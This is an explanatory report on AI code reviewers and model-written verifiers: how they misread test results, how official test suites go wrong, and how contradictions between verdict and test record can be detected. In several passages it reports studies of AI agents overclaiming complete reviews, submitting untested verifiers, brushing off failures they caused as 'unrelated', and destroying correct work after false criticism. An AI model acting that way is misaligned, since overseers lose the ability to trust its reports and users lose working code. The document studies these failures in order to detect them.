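Both reviewers have the same catch rate, but most of the first reviewer's rejections are wrong. With these numbers, half of a reviewer's rejections are wrong when its false-fail rate is 22.5%. Five of Mahmud's 12 reviewers exceeded that rate on correct hardware modules.

The share of fail verdicts that are wrong grows as the coding agent improves. If 900 of the 1,000 patches are correct, the reviewer that wrongly fails 5% of correct patches fails 45 of them. It also catches 90 of the 100 defective patches, so a third of its fail verdicts are wrong.

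Uncertainty in the labels also affects this calculation. If 10 in every 100 programs are defective, the replication estimates that 59% of fail verdicts from its longest prompt would be wrong according to the stronger tests, but 35% according to the corrected labels. If 30 in every 100 are defective, the estimates fall to 27% and 12%.

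## How far can a failing test be trusted?

A reviewer that always followed its tool results would never misread a verdict, but it would repeat every error in those results. People or models write the tests, and a faulty test can fail correct code just as a faulty reviewer can reject it.

### Where the expected answer comes from

Before a test can check a result, somebody has to work out the right answer. Software testing researchers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. In the earlier shop website example, a product rated 4 and 5 should clearly have an average of 4.5, but what the page should show for a product with no ratings is less obvious. A zero, a blank and a short message would all be reasonable. If the written requirement doesn't specify one, the test's author has to choose, and a test that expects a zero will fail a patch that shows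 a blank.

Programmers can avoid the choice by recording what the current version returns and treating that as correct. Such a test catches accidental changes, but it also fails when somebody changes the behaviour on purpose. Two tests failed for this reason in the lkml case described earlier, where a previous request had changed the output they checked.

Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write tests for patches under review and found that some tests were too strict and others too loose. For one Django task, the generated test required behaviour not requested in the bug report. Both the agent's patch and the reference patch, which the benchmark treats as correct, failed this test. For another Django task, the generated test covered only part of the requested change. The agent's patch passed this test but failed the official suite.

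### A test that has to fail first

Running a test on a reference patch shows whether the test is too strict, but a pipeline that reviews a new bug fix has no reference patch. Guo and colleagues therefore ran the generated tests on the unpatched code, which still has the bug, and kept only those that failed, as an official fail-to-pass test must. They also discarded tests that failed only because of a setup or environment error, then ran the rest on the patched code.

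In one case, Django could give uploaded files inconsistent access permissions. The generated test saved a file and checked that its permission code was 0644. On the unpatched code, the file got 0600, so the test correctly failed. The test passed on the patched code, and the patch was correct.

This check shows that a test detects something missing from the old code, but not that the test requires the correct behavior. The loose Django test failed on the unpatched code as required, and a test that is too strict will normally fail there too.

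On a set of 121 patches, when a screened test still failed after the patch, the patch was defective 82% of the time. When the test passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure caused by the patch can support a rejection, but that one passing test can't establish that a patch is correct, because a single generated test covers much less behaviour than an official suite. One genuine failure is enough to reject a patch because a correct patch has to get everything right.

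That argument is sound, but the two percentages are weak evidence for it. Judging by the published totals, they rest on 11 failing results, 9 of them right, and 10 passing results, 3 of them right. Of those 21 patches, 16 were defective, so a test that failed patches at random would have been right about 76% of the time, and one that passed them at random about 24%. The generated tests did only about 6 points better than chance on both failing and passing results.

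By the same arithmetic, the tests failed 9 of 16 defective patches and 2 of 5 correct ones. If half of the patches had been correct, failing and passing results would each have been right about 58% of the time. If 80% had been correct, only about a quarter of the failing results would have been right. Five correct patches are too few to measure a false-fail rate, but the calculation shows that a precision of 82% can't be assumed for a pipeline whose coding agent is usually right.

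Most patches never got a usable generated test. While developing the method, Guo and colleagues suspected the test environment was the cause, so they reran 18 unsuccessful tests in a more faithful copy of each project's environment. The reruns produced no additional decisions because the tests themselves were faulty.

### When a model writes the whole verifier

A verifier is a program that decides whether a piece of work passes, usually by running several checks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, including fixes to real software projects, simulated customer service and calls to other programs. Each model got the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid hidden solutions.

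Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. On the software fixes, verifiers accepted only 40% of valid solutions, averaged across models.

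In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of these false fails came from verifiers that had failed every solution to their task, valid or not. A fail from such a verifier tells us nothing about whether the solution is valid. This fault is easy to find by running the verifier on one solution known to be valid.

One of these verifiers, written by GPT-6 Astra, was for a task in which a bank's service agent had to submit a card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. The verifier's list of permitted tools left out a lookup of past disputes that the task allowed. Before submitting the verifier, the model tried it on a solution it believed was correct, and the verifier returned "fail". The model had used up its allowance of runs in the environment, so the verifier couldn't replay the solution. The model acknowledged that it hadn't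 finished testing and submitted the verifier anyway. On the hidden cases, the verifier treated the lookup as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions.

The model was right that the blocked run showed little about its trial solution, but this also left it with no evidence that its verifier could accept any solution. Even a completed run would not have exposed the fault, because the trial solution didn't use the missing lookup.

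Other verifiers passed their authors' trials but still rejected valid work, because the trial solutions shared the verifiers' assumptions. Two verifiers for a fix to Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, treated a folder containing its 3D code as off limits. The trial solutions edited other folders and passed, but all four valid hidden patches failed. Yin and colleagues chose such cases to explain the errors, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

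*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a system designed to help models write better verifiers. The system tells the model what evidence the verifier will see and supplies nine principles for writing checks, along with a library of rules for fields such as finance and airline bookings. With the same underlying model, its verifiers agreed with official verdicts better than verifiers written by seven general-purpose agent programs. Yet on Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while rejecting 97% of submissions containing no work. The two papers share three authors, so their results are not independent.

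In one experiment, extra information made the verifiers worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the writing principles but kept the list of evidence and the rule library, the model wrote more checks for customer-service tasks and rejected more correct work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79 with all three aids, 0.56 with none, and 0.25 with only the evidence list and rule library. Each added check can fail correct work, so a longer test suite isn't necessarily more trustworthy.

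### Faults in official suites

Official suites have faults too, and the two audits of benchmarks found more false passes than false fails. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their 267 original tasks because of such faults. Terminal-Bench's parser, mentioned earlier, counts skipped tests as passes and accounted for 35 of those tasks. Another Terminal-Bench check looked for an unwanted alert on a web page and passed when the browser failed to start, because no alert appeared. In three SWE-bench tasks, SWE-bench's parser misread "<-" as a test's status, and a run in which it counted no tests got full marks.

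Zhang and colleagues tested the official verifiers of six benchmarks on deliberately flawed solutions. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, a reference patch with one block of changes removed still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. A checker in another benchmark compared only five totals for a set of transactions, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". A model judge in one benchmark made the opposite error, rejecting a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks.

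These audits probably understate how often official tests fail correct work. Removing part of a correct patch can reveal tests that are too loose, but not tests that are too strict. Zhang and colleagues also excluded any task whose reference solution failed in their environment, which removed 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. They attribute these failures to their setup rather than to the tests, which is reasonable for an audit of tests. But a reviewer agent in the same setup would have seen an official test fail a correct solution in a third of the tasks.

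According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI and flagged 61% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version used in several of the studies above, came from the tasks that remained after this screening.

### How often is a recorded fail wrong?

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs scored as failures by five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They judged 23 of those verdicts wrong, or 15.3% (interval 10% to 22%). In 16 cases, the checker had rejected work that satisfied the task. In the other 7, the task was impossible or the environment had blocked it.

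In one of the rejected runs, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the checker failed the answer. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. In another broken task, one search engine returned an error and the next required the visitor to prove they were human.

The share of fail verdicts judged wrong varied between benchmarks, from none of 24 in WorkArena, which checks database records for office tasks, to 5 of 23 in each of WebArena and AssistantBench, where agents work on websites. These samples are small, so the differences are only suggestive. The overall share also varied with the judge. Two language models and two groups of people labelled the same 104 runs, including all those on which the models had disagreed, and the share they called wrong ranged from 8% to 20%. Dong and colleagues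 audited only fail verdicts, so their study can't show whether these checkers are too strict overall.

Even with an error rate of about 15%, tests can be a better guide than a model's opinion. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-coded checks and a model judge against human verdicts on 120 runs in desktop programs. The checks agreed with the human verdicts on 113 runs, and the judge agreed on 95. The judge read the agent's actions and looked at screenshots, while the checks read the application's own data. Reading the data helps when a mistake is hard to see, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

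The checks were this good only after repairs. Wei and colleagues first had an agent do 450 simple tasks and compared each check's result with a model's evaluation of the same run. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and they traced 76 of the disagreements (48%) to an error in the check. An automated process repaired 68 of these. The checks' agreement with people on the 120 runs rose from 85% to 94%, so the unrepaired checks were only about 6 points better than the judge.

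A model's objection can be a good reason to inspect a check, even when the check is more accurate on average than the model. Wei and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours programs over models because it left out 17 tasks that needed a visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

### Believing a broken tool

Models also make the opposite error to verdict misreading, accepting tool results they could have recognised as wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and altered their results. The models repeated plausible false content in 68% of cases with web search, 40% with summaries by another model, and 36% with a tool that ran code.

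The last of these is the closest to running a test. The models had to solve 300 arithmetic problems, such as a division or a logarithm, by writing and running a program. After each run, the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed the numbers' signs. Without tools, the models solved 85% of these problems on average, but when they saw the altered output, they gave the altered answer 34% of the time on problems they could solve alone.

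GPT-OSS-120B did so 59% of the time. It was one of two models that judged all 122 patches correctly when Guo and colleagues supplied the official test results. That perfect record shows that it followed accurate results, but not that it would have noticed inaccurate ones.

Some models gave the wrong answer after stating the right one. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, which had mentioned the correct value in 64% and 73% of the coding runs where they adopted the altered result. Across the search and coding tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user of a problem. The judges that Brown and colleagues studied behaved similarly when they confirmed that the work was correct and then deferred to an expert's note.

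How a result reaches the model may also matter. Six of the models adopted altered numbers in 40% of cases when a tool returned them, but in only 2% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. The models had tools only in the first condition, so the label "tool result" may not fully explain the gap. For search results and summaries, the way they were delivered made little difference.

Yang and colleagues tried several instructions on the same six models. The table shows how often the models adopted altered results, and how accurate they were when the results were correct.

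| Instruction | Search: adopted | Search: accuracy | Summaries: adopted | Summaries: accuracy | Code: adopted | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 94% | 39% | 68% | 40% | 100% |
| Compare results with what you know | 68% | 91% | 29% | 64% | 31% | 100% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70% | 94% | 35% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Asking models to rely more on their own knowledge or to run another check helped a little, but neither instruction came close to solving the problem. The first also made models doubt some correct results, and the second left their accuracy roughly unchanged.

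### What should it take to overrule a test?

A reviewer is right to overrule a test result when the result doesn't bear on whether the patch meets its requirement. An impression that the code looks fine is poor evidence that the result is irrelevant, because models judged patches badly by reading alone. The reviewer should have to produce evidence that others can confirm with another run or by checking the written requirement.

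| Reason to set the result aside | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| The patch did not cause the failure | The same test fails in the same way on the unpatched code, and it doesn't test the requested change |
| The test never reached the code | The error message or a count of zero tests, followed by a completed run |
| The test is too strict | The condition that failed, the wording of the requirement, and a valid solution that also fails |
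| A passing test is too loose | An input that the requirement covers and on which the patch gives the wrong result |

If an old test for an unrelated feature fails both before and after the patch, the patch didn't break it. But if a fail-to-pass test fails both times, the fix probably doesn't work, so the reviewer has to know what the test was for. Comparing results from before and after the patch is also useful for checks that don't run the code. During development, Guo and colleagues found that such a check would have rejected two correct patches because of errors that already existed.

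A blocked test needs a new run because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the condition it was meant to check is still unresolved after its result is discarded. Losing a reason to fail the patch doesn't give the reviewer a reason to pass it.

It is hardest to prove that a test is too strict, because a new bug fix usually comes without a reference solution. A reviewer can write a second solution, but the trials in *VerifierBench* show that a model's own examples can easily share its mistaken assumptions, so the wording of the requirement is better evidence. If the requirement doesn't settle whether the test is too strict, neither the test nor the reviewer can, and somebody has to decide what the code should do.

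The evidence should also come from what the software did, because an agent's account of its work can easily be wrong or faked. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank task in which the agent had to record that it had verified a customer's identity. When they removed that step from an otherwise correct run, one generated verifier passed the run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation. A verifier that required the database record correctly failed it.

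Whoever reviews the dispute needs all of that evidence. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from their two model judges, one judge identified 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other identified 6 instead of 10.

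## How can a contradiction be detected automatically?

Few teams will read every review closely enough to notice when a reviewer has misstated the test output. An ordinary program can compare the reviewer's stated reasons with the test result if both are in a structured form. The procedure below is a proposal. It combines checks that researchers have used separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on code reviewers.

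### What the program needs

The program needs a typed record of the test run, which is a set of named values that software can compare without interpreting any text. For the patch to the shop's rating function, the record might look like this:

```
exit_code: 0       code_version: 4f2a9c
collected: 12      passed: 12
failed: 0          skipped: 0
```

These values should come from the test runner itself. Most runners can write a structured file as well as the printed report, and reading that file avoids errors in parsing text. A bug fix needs separate entries for the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Guo and colleagues store a similar record for their ground-truth labels. For an Astropy submission in which the agent changed nothing, the record holds "false" for the fail-to-pass tests and "true" for the pass-to-pass tests.

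The program labels the record "unusable", "failed", or "passed". The record is "unusable" if the code has changed since the run, a required test did not run, or the exit code doesn't match the counts. Otherwise, it is "failed" if any required test failed and "passed" if they all passed.

The reviewer's answer must contain a verdict, a reason and at least one quotation. Guo and colleagues asked their reviewers for all three, but let them write the reason in their own words. A program can compare reasons more easily if the reviewer also picks one from a short list, such as "tests passed", "tests failed", "fault not covered by the tests", "failure does not count" and "other". Adding fields to a prompt can change the verdicts, as it did when Jin and Chen asked for explanations and fixes, so a team should measure its false-fail rate before and after adding them.

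### The procedure

```
check(record, answer, test_output):
  flags = []
  if verdict, reason or quotation is missing:
    add "incomplete answer"
  if the reason is about test results:
    for each quotation:
      line = find(quotation, test_output)
      if line is not found:
        add "quotation not in output"
      else if line shows no result:
        add "quotation shows no result"
      else if line contradicts the reason:
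        add "quotation contradicts reason"
  add table[outcome(record), verdict, reason]
  return flags
```

The last step looks up the combination of outcome, verdict and reason in a table:

| Test outcome | Verdict | Stated reason | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Any | Tests failed | Contradiction |
| Failed | Any | Tests passed | Contradiction |
| Passed | Fail | Fault not covered by the tests | Disagreement: check the fault |
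| Failed | Pass | Failure does not count | Disagreement: check the evidence |
| Passed | Fail | Other | Override: check whether the reason is relevant |
| Failed | Pass | Other | Override: check whether the reason is relevant |
| Unusable | Any | Tests passed or tests failed | Unsupported claim |
| All other combinations | | | No conflict found |

The disagreement label keeps the program from treating a useful objection as an error. The two contradiction rows apply to any verdict, so they also catch a reviewer that misstates the tests but happens to reach the right decision. These checks don't require knowing whether the patch is correct.

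A program that searches the log for quotations should ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, but no other differences. It also has to check that the quoted line shows a result. In one printed vote on an Astropy patch, Llama 3.1 8B gave failed tests as its reason, but its two quotations were only the names of commands that the coding agent had run. The program could find those names in the log, but they don't show whether anything passed.

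### Running it on the PHP votes

Llama's five votes against the correct PHP-CS-Fixer patch make a good test. Llama explained each vote in free text, but it claimed every time that tests failed, so all five votes get the label "tests failed".

| Vote | Is the quotation in the test output? | Does it fit the reason? | Label from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No quotation printed | Cannot check | Contradiction |
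| 2 | One is, the other comes from the unchecked notes | No | Contradiction |
| 3 | No, one word differs | Cannot check | Contradiction |
| 4 | Yes, if the search ignores capitals | No | Contradiction |
| 5 | Yes | No | Contradiction |

The comparison with the record catches all five votes on its own. The quotation checks show what kind of error each one contains. They also provide some protection if the reviewer picks the wrong reason from the list. (Guo and colleagues describe the first vote as quoting a pass too, so the printed version is probably shortened.)

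The votes also show why the search must be strict. The altered line in the third vote differs from the original in only 3 of 78 characters, so a search that accepts near matches would probably accept it. Searching for "fail" would be even worse, because the name "FAIL_TO_PASS" contains that word whatever the result. However, the fourth vote starts its quotations with a small "o" instead of a capital, and the search shouldn't count that as an alteration.

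Checking quotations alone would miss the opposite error. Llama, for example, accepted an empty submission by citing only the line about the pass-to-pass tests. That line exists and fits the reason given. The contradiction is visible only in the full record, which includes the failed fail-to-pass tests.

Guo and colleagues' audit of 198 false fails gives a rough idea of how much each check would add. The quotation checks should catch the 173 self-contradictions, but detecting the 24 cases of selective citation would probably require the record.

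### A misreading that gets through

Llama's first vote also repeated the user's complaint about the PHP rule. If Llama had given only this reason and labelled it "fault not covered by the tests", the program would have recorded a disagreement, even though the fail-to-pass tests cover this fault and had passed.

The program can't detect this because it has no information about what each test covers. One solution is to require an example input with every alleged fault and run the patched code on it. Here the user's report includes one, a string containing `${name['key']}`, which the patched rule should rewrite correctly.

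A reviewer can also invent a plausible reason that involves no tests. In one case, a false expert note led a judge to fail an agent over the name of a Chinese fiddle, and the judge cited a real fact from its sources. The judge's answer doesn't contradict the record, so a checker can detect the note's influence only by comparing the run with one that didn't include the note.

### Four rules in a fact-checking system

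A published system that checks factual claims uses rules of this kind, and its developers measured their effect. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 293 claims along with passages of evidence. The model returned a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted", and rated for each passage whether it supported or refuted the claim and how confident it was. A program then applied four rules:

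1. **Matching stance.** A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model rated the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
2. **Coverage.** A verdict of "supported" needs the model to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim.
3. **Conflict.** If the model rated passages in both directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
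4. **Attribution.** If the claim reports what somebody said, a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes the speaker, the statement and the time.

If a verdict broke a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information". The table shows the results for each rule when the system searched small collections of relevant evidence.

| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
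|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215. The attribution rule, which first searches for reporting words, caused most of the loss. For example, it reviewed a claim that a share of revenue "goes to states" because the search mistook "states" for a verb.

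The matching-stance rule found real contradictions. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the relevant passage, correctly rated it as refuting the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but put "supported" in the verdict field. Five of the rule's nine replacements followed this pattern. In all five, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

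This rule removed three correct verdicts because they lacked the required rating. In two cases, two passages supported the claim only in combination, so neither had that rating. In the third, the model had left out the ratings. A code reviewer that omits a quotation can cause the same kind of false alarm, so the procedure above treats an incomplete answer separately from a contradiction.

The effect of the rules also depends on the model. Pavlíček and colleagues ran an earlier version, without the attribution rule, on ten models. The net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen, and the worst result came from a model that often reported incomplete coverage for claims it called supported. In total, the program replaced 114 verdicts. In 27 of these, the verdict was the opposite of every rating the model had given with enough confidence. The ratings supported the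 correct verdict in 19 of the 27.

These rules can compare the model's factual claims only with its own ratings, because there is no exit code to check those claims against. A code reviewer's statement about tests can be compared with a record that the reviewer didn't write, which should make the check more reliable.

### Using a second model

Reviewers' free-text reasons need interpretation, which a second model can do at scale. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check explanations and instructed it to ignore whether the code was correct. It could answer "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear", and had to give a short piece of text as evidence so that people could audit its answer.

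This kind of check finds verdicts that contradict their own explanations, but it misses most verdict misreading. "The tests failed" is a good reason to reject a patch, so a model given only the verdict and the reason would probably classify most of the PHP votes as consistent. To detect the misreading, it would also need the test result.

A reviewer can also appear more consistent if it writes its verdict before its critique. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether judges' critiques supported their verdicts on medical and scientific answers. In seven of eight settings, critiques were more consistent with the verdict when they were written after it. This is plausibly because the judge writes the critique to fit a decision it has already made. If so, high consistency is not evidence that the judge read anything correctly.

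In one version of its prompt, *ToolFailBench* (2026) has a model judge quote the record of tool calls word for word, then look for values in the agent's answer that match the tool's result and values that the tool never returned. The judge uses this evidence to separate agents that ignored a result from agents that made one up.

It is more dependable to let a program establish what happened and use the model only to interpret language. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), with agents that had to review sets of files. Three of the five tasks were code reviews, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. A program searched the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. If none of a file's unique lines appeared, the agent had not seen its contents.

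In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Claude Opus 4.8 received the agent's final report and the list of unread files, and judged whether the report claimed a complete review. It found such a claim in 409 of the 774 runs (53%). In one of them, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had opened 175, and its review missed a planted defect in one of the other 46. A false claim like this also contradicts the reviewer's tools, but it concerns what the reviewer did rather than what a test showed.

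### Comparing a run with a control run

A control run can reveal influences that the reviewer doesn't mention. The pipeline repeats the review without the suspect material, such as an earlier reviewer's opinion, and compares the two verdicts. If removing an opinion that contains no evidence changes the verdict, that opinion probably influenced the original verdict.

Brown and colleagues used this design to study false expert notes. An ordinary program can detect that a verdict changed, but explaining why is harder. The study's panel of models was unreliable at this even though it could read both runs and the correct answer, which a working pipeline wouldn't have.

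Each version needs several runs because verdicts also change by chance. Three runs per version, as in the study, would mean six reviews per patch, so the method makes more sense for periodic audits than for every change.

### Why repetition misses stable errors

Repeating a review with the same input is simpler and shows how much the verdict varies by chance. Smyth and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In 43 of the 69 split cases, the verdicts differed mainly on whether the agent had claimed a complete review or had only failed to mention the gap.

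These numbers measure repeatability rather than accuracy, since a judge that misreads a sentence the same way all eight times also gives a unanimous verdict.

Setting the randomness to zero doesn't guarantee stable verdicts either. Pavlíček and colleagues did this and reran the same requests for all 293 claims. The verdict changed for 20 of them, and in 11 cases it went from right to wrong or the reverse. Accuracy can stay almost the same even when individual verdicts change. Here it moved by only one claim on each of the three datasets because the changes nearly cancelled out.

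Suppose a reviewer misreads a particular test result with probability p each time, and otherwise reaches the right verdict. The chance that k independent reviews disagree with each other is:

chance of disagreement = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With five reviews and p = 20%, this is about 67%, so repetition will usually expose the problem. It falls to about 23% at p = 95% and to zero at p = 100%. Repetition therefore works worst on cases the reviewer almost always gets wrong, like the PHP patch.

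Adding more votes has the same limitation. When Guo and colleagues gave reviewers the official test results, going from five votes to nine raised the average share of correct decisions only from 97.8% to 98.5%. This suggests that many of the remaining errors recur from vote to vote.

### Swapping the test result

Researchers should be able to detect a stable misreading by switching the test result between pass and fail while keeping everything else the same. A reviewer that uses the result should normally pass the patch when the tests pass and fail it when they fail. No published study of code reviewers appears to have made this switch. Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they added and removed official results rather than reversing them.

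Experiments in other fields suggest that such a test would be informative. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 493 pairs of chatbot responses. A model wrote each pair, with one response meant to satisfy a requirement and the other meant to violate it. The Qwen model, which judged each response separately, got both right in 37.7% of pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and got both wrong in 17.8%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so the judge was only modestly better than chance.

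*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a similar test of models that match patients to clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The most responsive of the ordinary language-model systems changed its decision in 65% of the valid cases. In the other cases, the decision may have rested on unstated reasons, or the model that checked the edited records may have wrongly approved some of them as valid.

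For code review, the test could work like this:

1. Choose patches for which the test result should decide the verdict.
2. Prepare two versions of the review that differ only in the test output. To get realistic failures, run the same tests on the unpatched code instead of editing the words.
3. Ask the reviewer what the tests showed, then ask for its verdict. Repeat each version several times.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

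| Verdict when tests pass | Verdict when tests fail | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The verdict follows the result |
| Fail | Fail | The passing result has no effect |
| Pass | Pass | The failing result has no effect |
| Fail | Pass | The reviewer reverses the result |

The first step matters because some changes to the evidence shouldn't change the verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests legal reasoning by swapping the law that applies to a case. Two laws can lead to the same outcome, so its cleaner measurement uses only cases where the swap changes the correct answer.

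The altered evidence also needs checking. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), three people examined 100 pieces of altered evidence and found, by majority vote, that only 88% fitted their intended label. An altered test report would have the same problem if it ended with "0 failed" but had an error message in the middle.

Asking the reviewer what the tests showed separates reading errors from decision errors. It also avoids rewarding blind trust in the output, which is false in one of the two versions. A good reviewer might correctly report a failure but still pass the patch because the error message doesn't match the patched code. The experiment works only if researchers control the tools, because a reviewer that can rerun the tests will discover the swap.

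### Measuring the detector

Before relying on a detector, a team needs to know how often its flags are right and how many misreadings it misses:

- precision = misreadings flagged ÷ all reviews flagged
- recall = misreadings flagged ÷ all misreadings

Both require labels from people who have read the exact test output and the reviewer's full answer. Ideally, two people label each review without seeing the detector's result, and a third settles any differences. They need separate labels for misreadings, legitimate disagreements and faults in the surrounding software, since a parser error can look exactly like a contradiction.

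Measuring precision takes fairly little labelling. If about 80% of the flags are right, labelling about 60 randomly chosen flags gives an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

Recall is much harder to estimate than precision because misreadings may be rare. Suppose a detector flags 120 of 10,000 reviews, and people confirm 90 of those as misreadings, for a precision of 75%. They then label a random 500 of the 9,880 unflagged reviews and find one more misreading. This suggests the detector missed about 20, for a recall of about 82%. But one case in 500 is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to 1.1%, so the recall could be as low as 45% or as high as 99%.

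If people label n unflagged reviews and find no misreadings, the true rate of misreadings among unflagged reviews could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 reviews with no misreadings, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

To estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs roughly 140 known misreadings. If 2% of reviews contain one, a random sample would have to include about 7,000 reviews. The team can label fewer reviews by sampling more heavily where misreadings are likely, such as among fail verdicts on patches that passed their tests, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

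A detector can also have low precision when errors are rare, even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reviews contain a misreading, and the detector catches 9 of them but also flags 0.5% of the reviews without one. It then produces about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

Planted cases can show whether each check works before the detector runs on real reviews. A developer can take a correct review, change "passed" to "failed" in its reason or quotation, and confirm that the detector flags the altered version but not the original. Smyth and colleagues validated their planted defects similarly, by requiring a model to report each defect when given all the relevant files and to report nothing when the defect or any necessary file was missing. Planted cases can't replace the labelled sample, though, because they contain only the kinds of misreading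 the developer thought of.

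## How should a conflict between verdict and tool result be settled?

When the tests pass but the reviewer fails the patch, the pipeline can follow the tests, follow the reviewer or ask a person. The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A false pass puts a bug into the shared code, while a false fail leads to at least another round of work, which sometimes makes the code worse.

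Let p be the chance that the patch is defective, given everything the pipeline knows. Passing the patch then costs p × (cost of a false pass) on average, while failing it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false fail). Failing it is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false fail ÷ (cost of a false fail + cost of a false pass)

If a false fail costs $10 and a false pass costs $200, as it might for a payments service, the pipeline should fail any patch with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong, even one that is 90% likely to be correct. If a false pass also costs only $10, perhaps because the code is a prototype, the threshold is 50%.

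### What an unnecessary fix can break

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which one agent wrote a patch, a second reviewed it and a third, the fixer, addressed the comments. The agents didn't share a conversation, and the fixer couldn't see the benchmark's tests. Across tasks from two open-source Python projects, review and fixing did not significantly change the average score.

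Imbue then took 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer, Vet, flagged 8 of them, six for needing more tests and two for possible errors. After the fixer responded, one of the 15 patches had become worse (7%, with an interval from near zero to 32%).

The comments were mostly reasonable, but the response to them caused the damage. In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the browser qutebrowser reads colour percentages, and Vet asked for tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes". Running that test on the code before the edits would have exposed the mistake.

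Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it got the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it got a summary, while Opus changed about 10 either way. On one task, Sonnet changed 113 lines across eight files after getting the full comments, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 of 17 to 8. With the summary, it changed four lines and the number of passing tests stayed the same. Telling the fixer it could skip issues it wasn't confident about eliminated the severe regressions.

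*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to false criticism. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent starts from correct work, either its own or inherited with evidence that supports it. A message or file then blames the work for a later problem without proposing a remedy. The facts that would disprove the accusation are on a system the agent can't reach, so it should keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. A program measures the damage by replaying later events, such as connections to a website.

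The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In one task, somebody blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed, then removed the certificate and took the site off HTTPS. Claude Opus 5 damaged work in 20% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited evidence supporting the work. The judges that confirmed an agent's work and then deferred to a false expert note behaved similarly.

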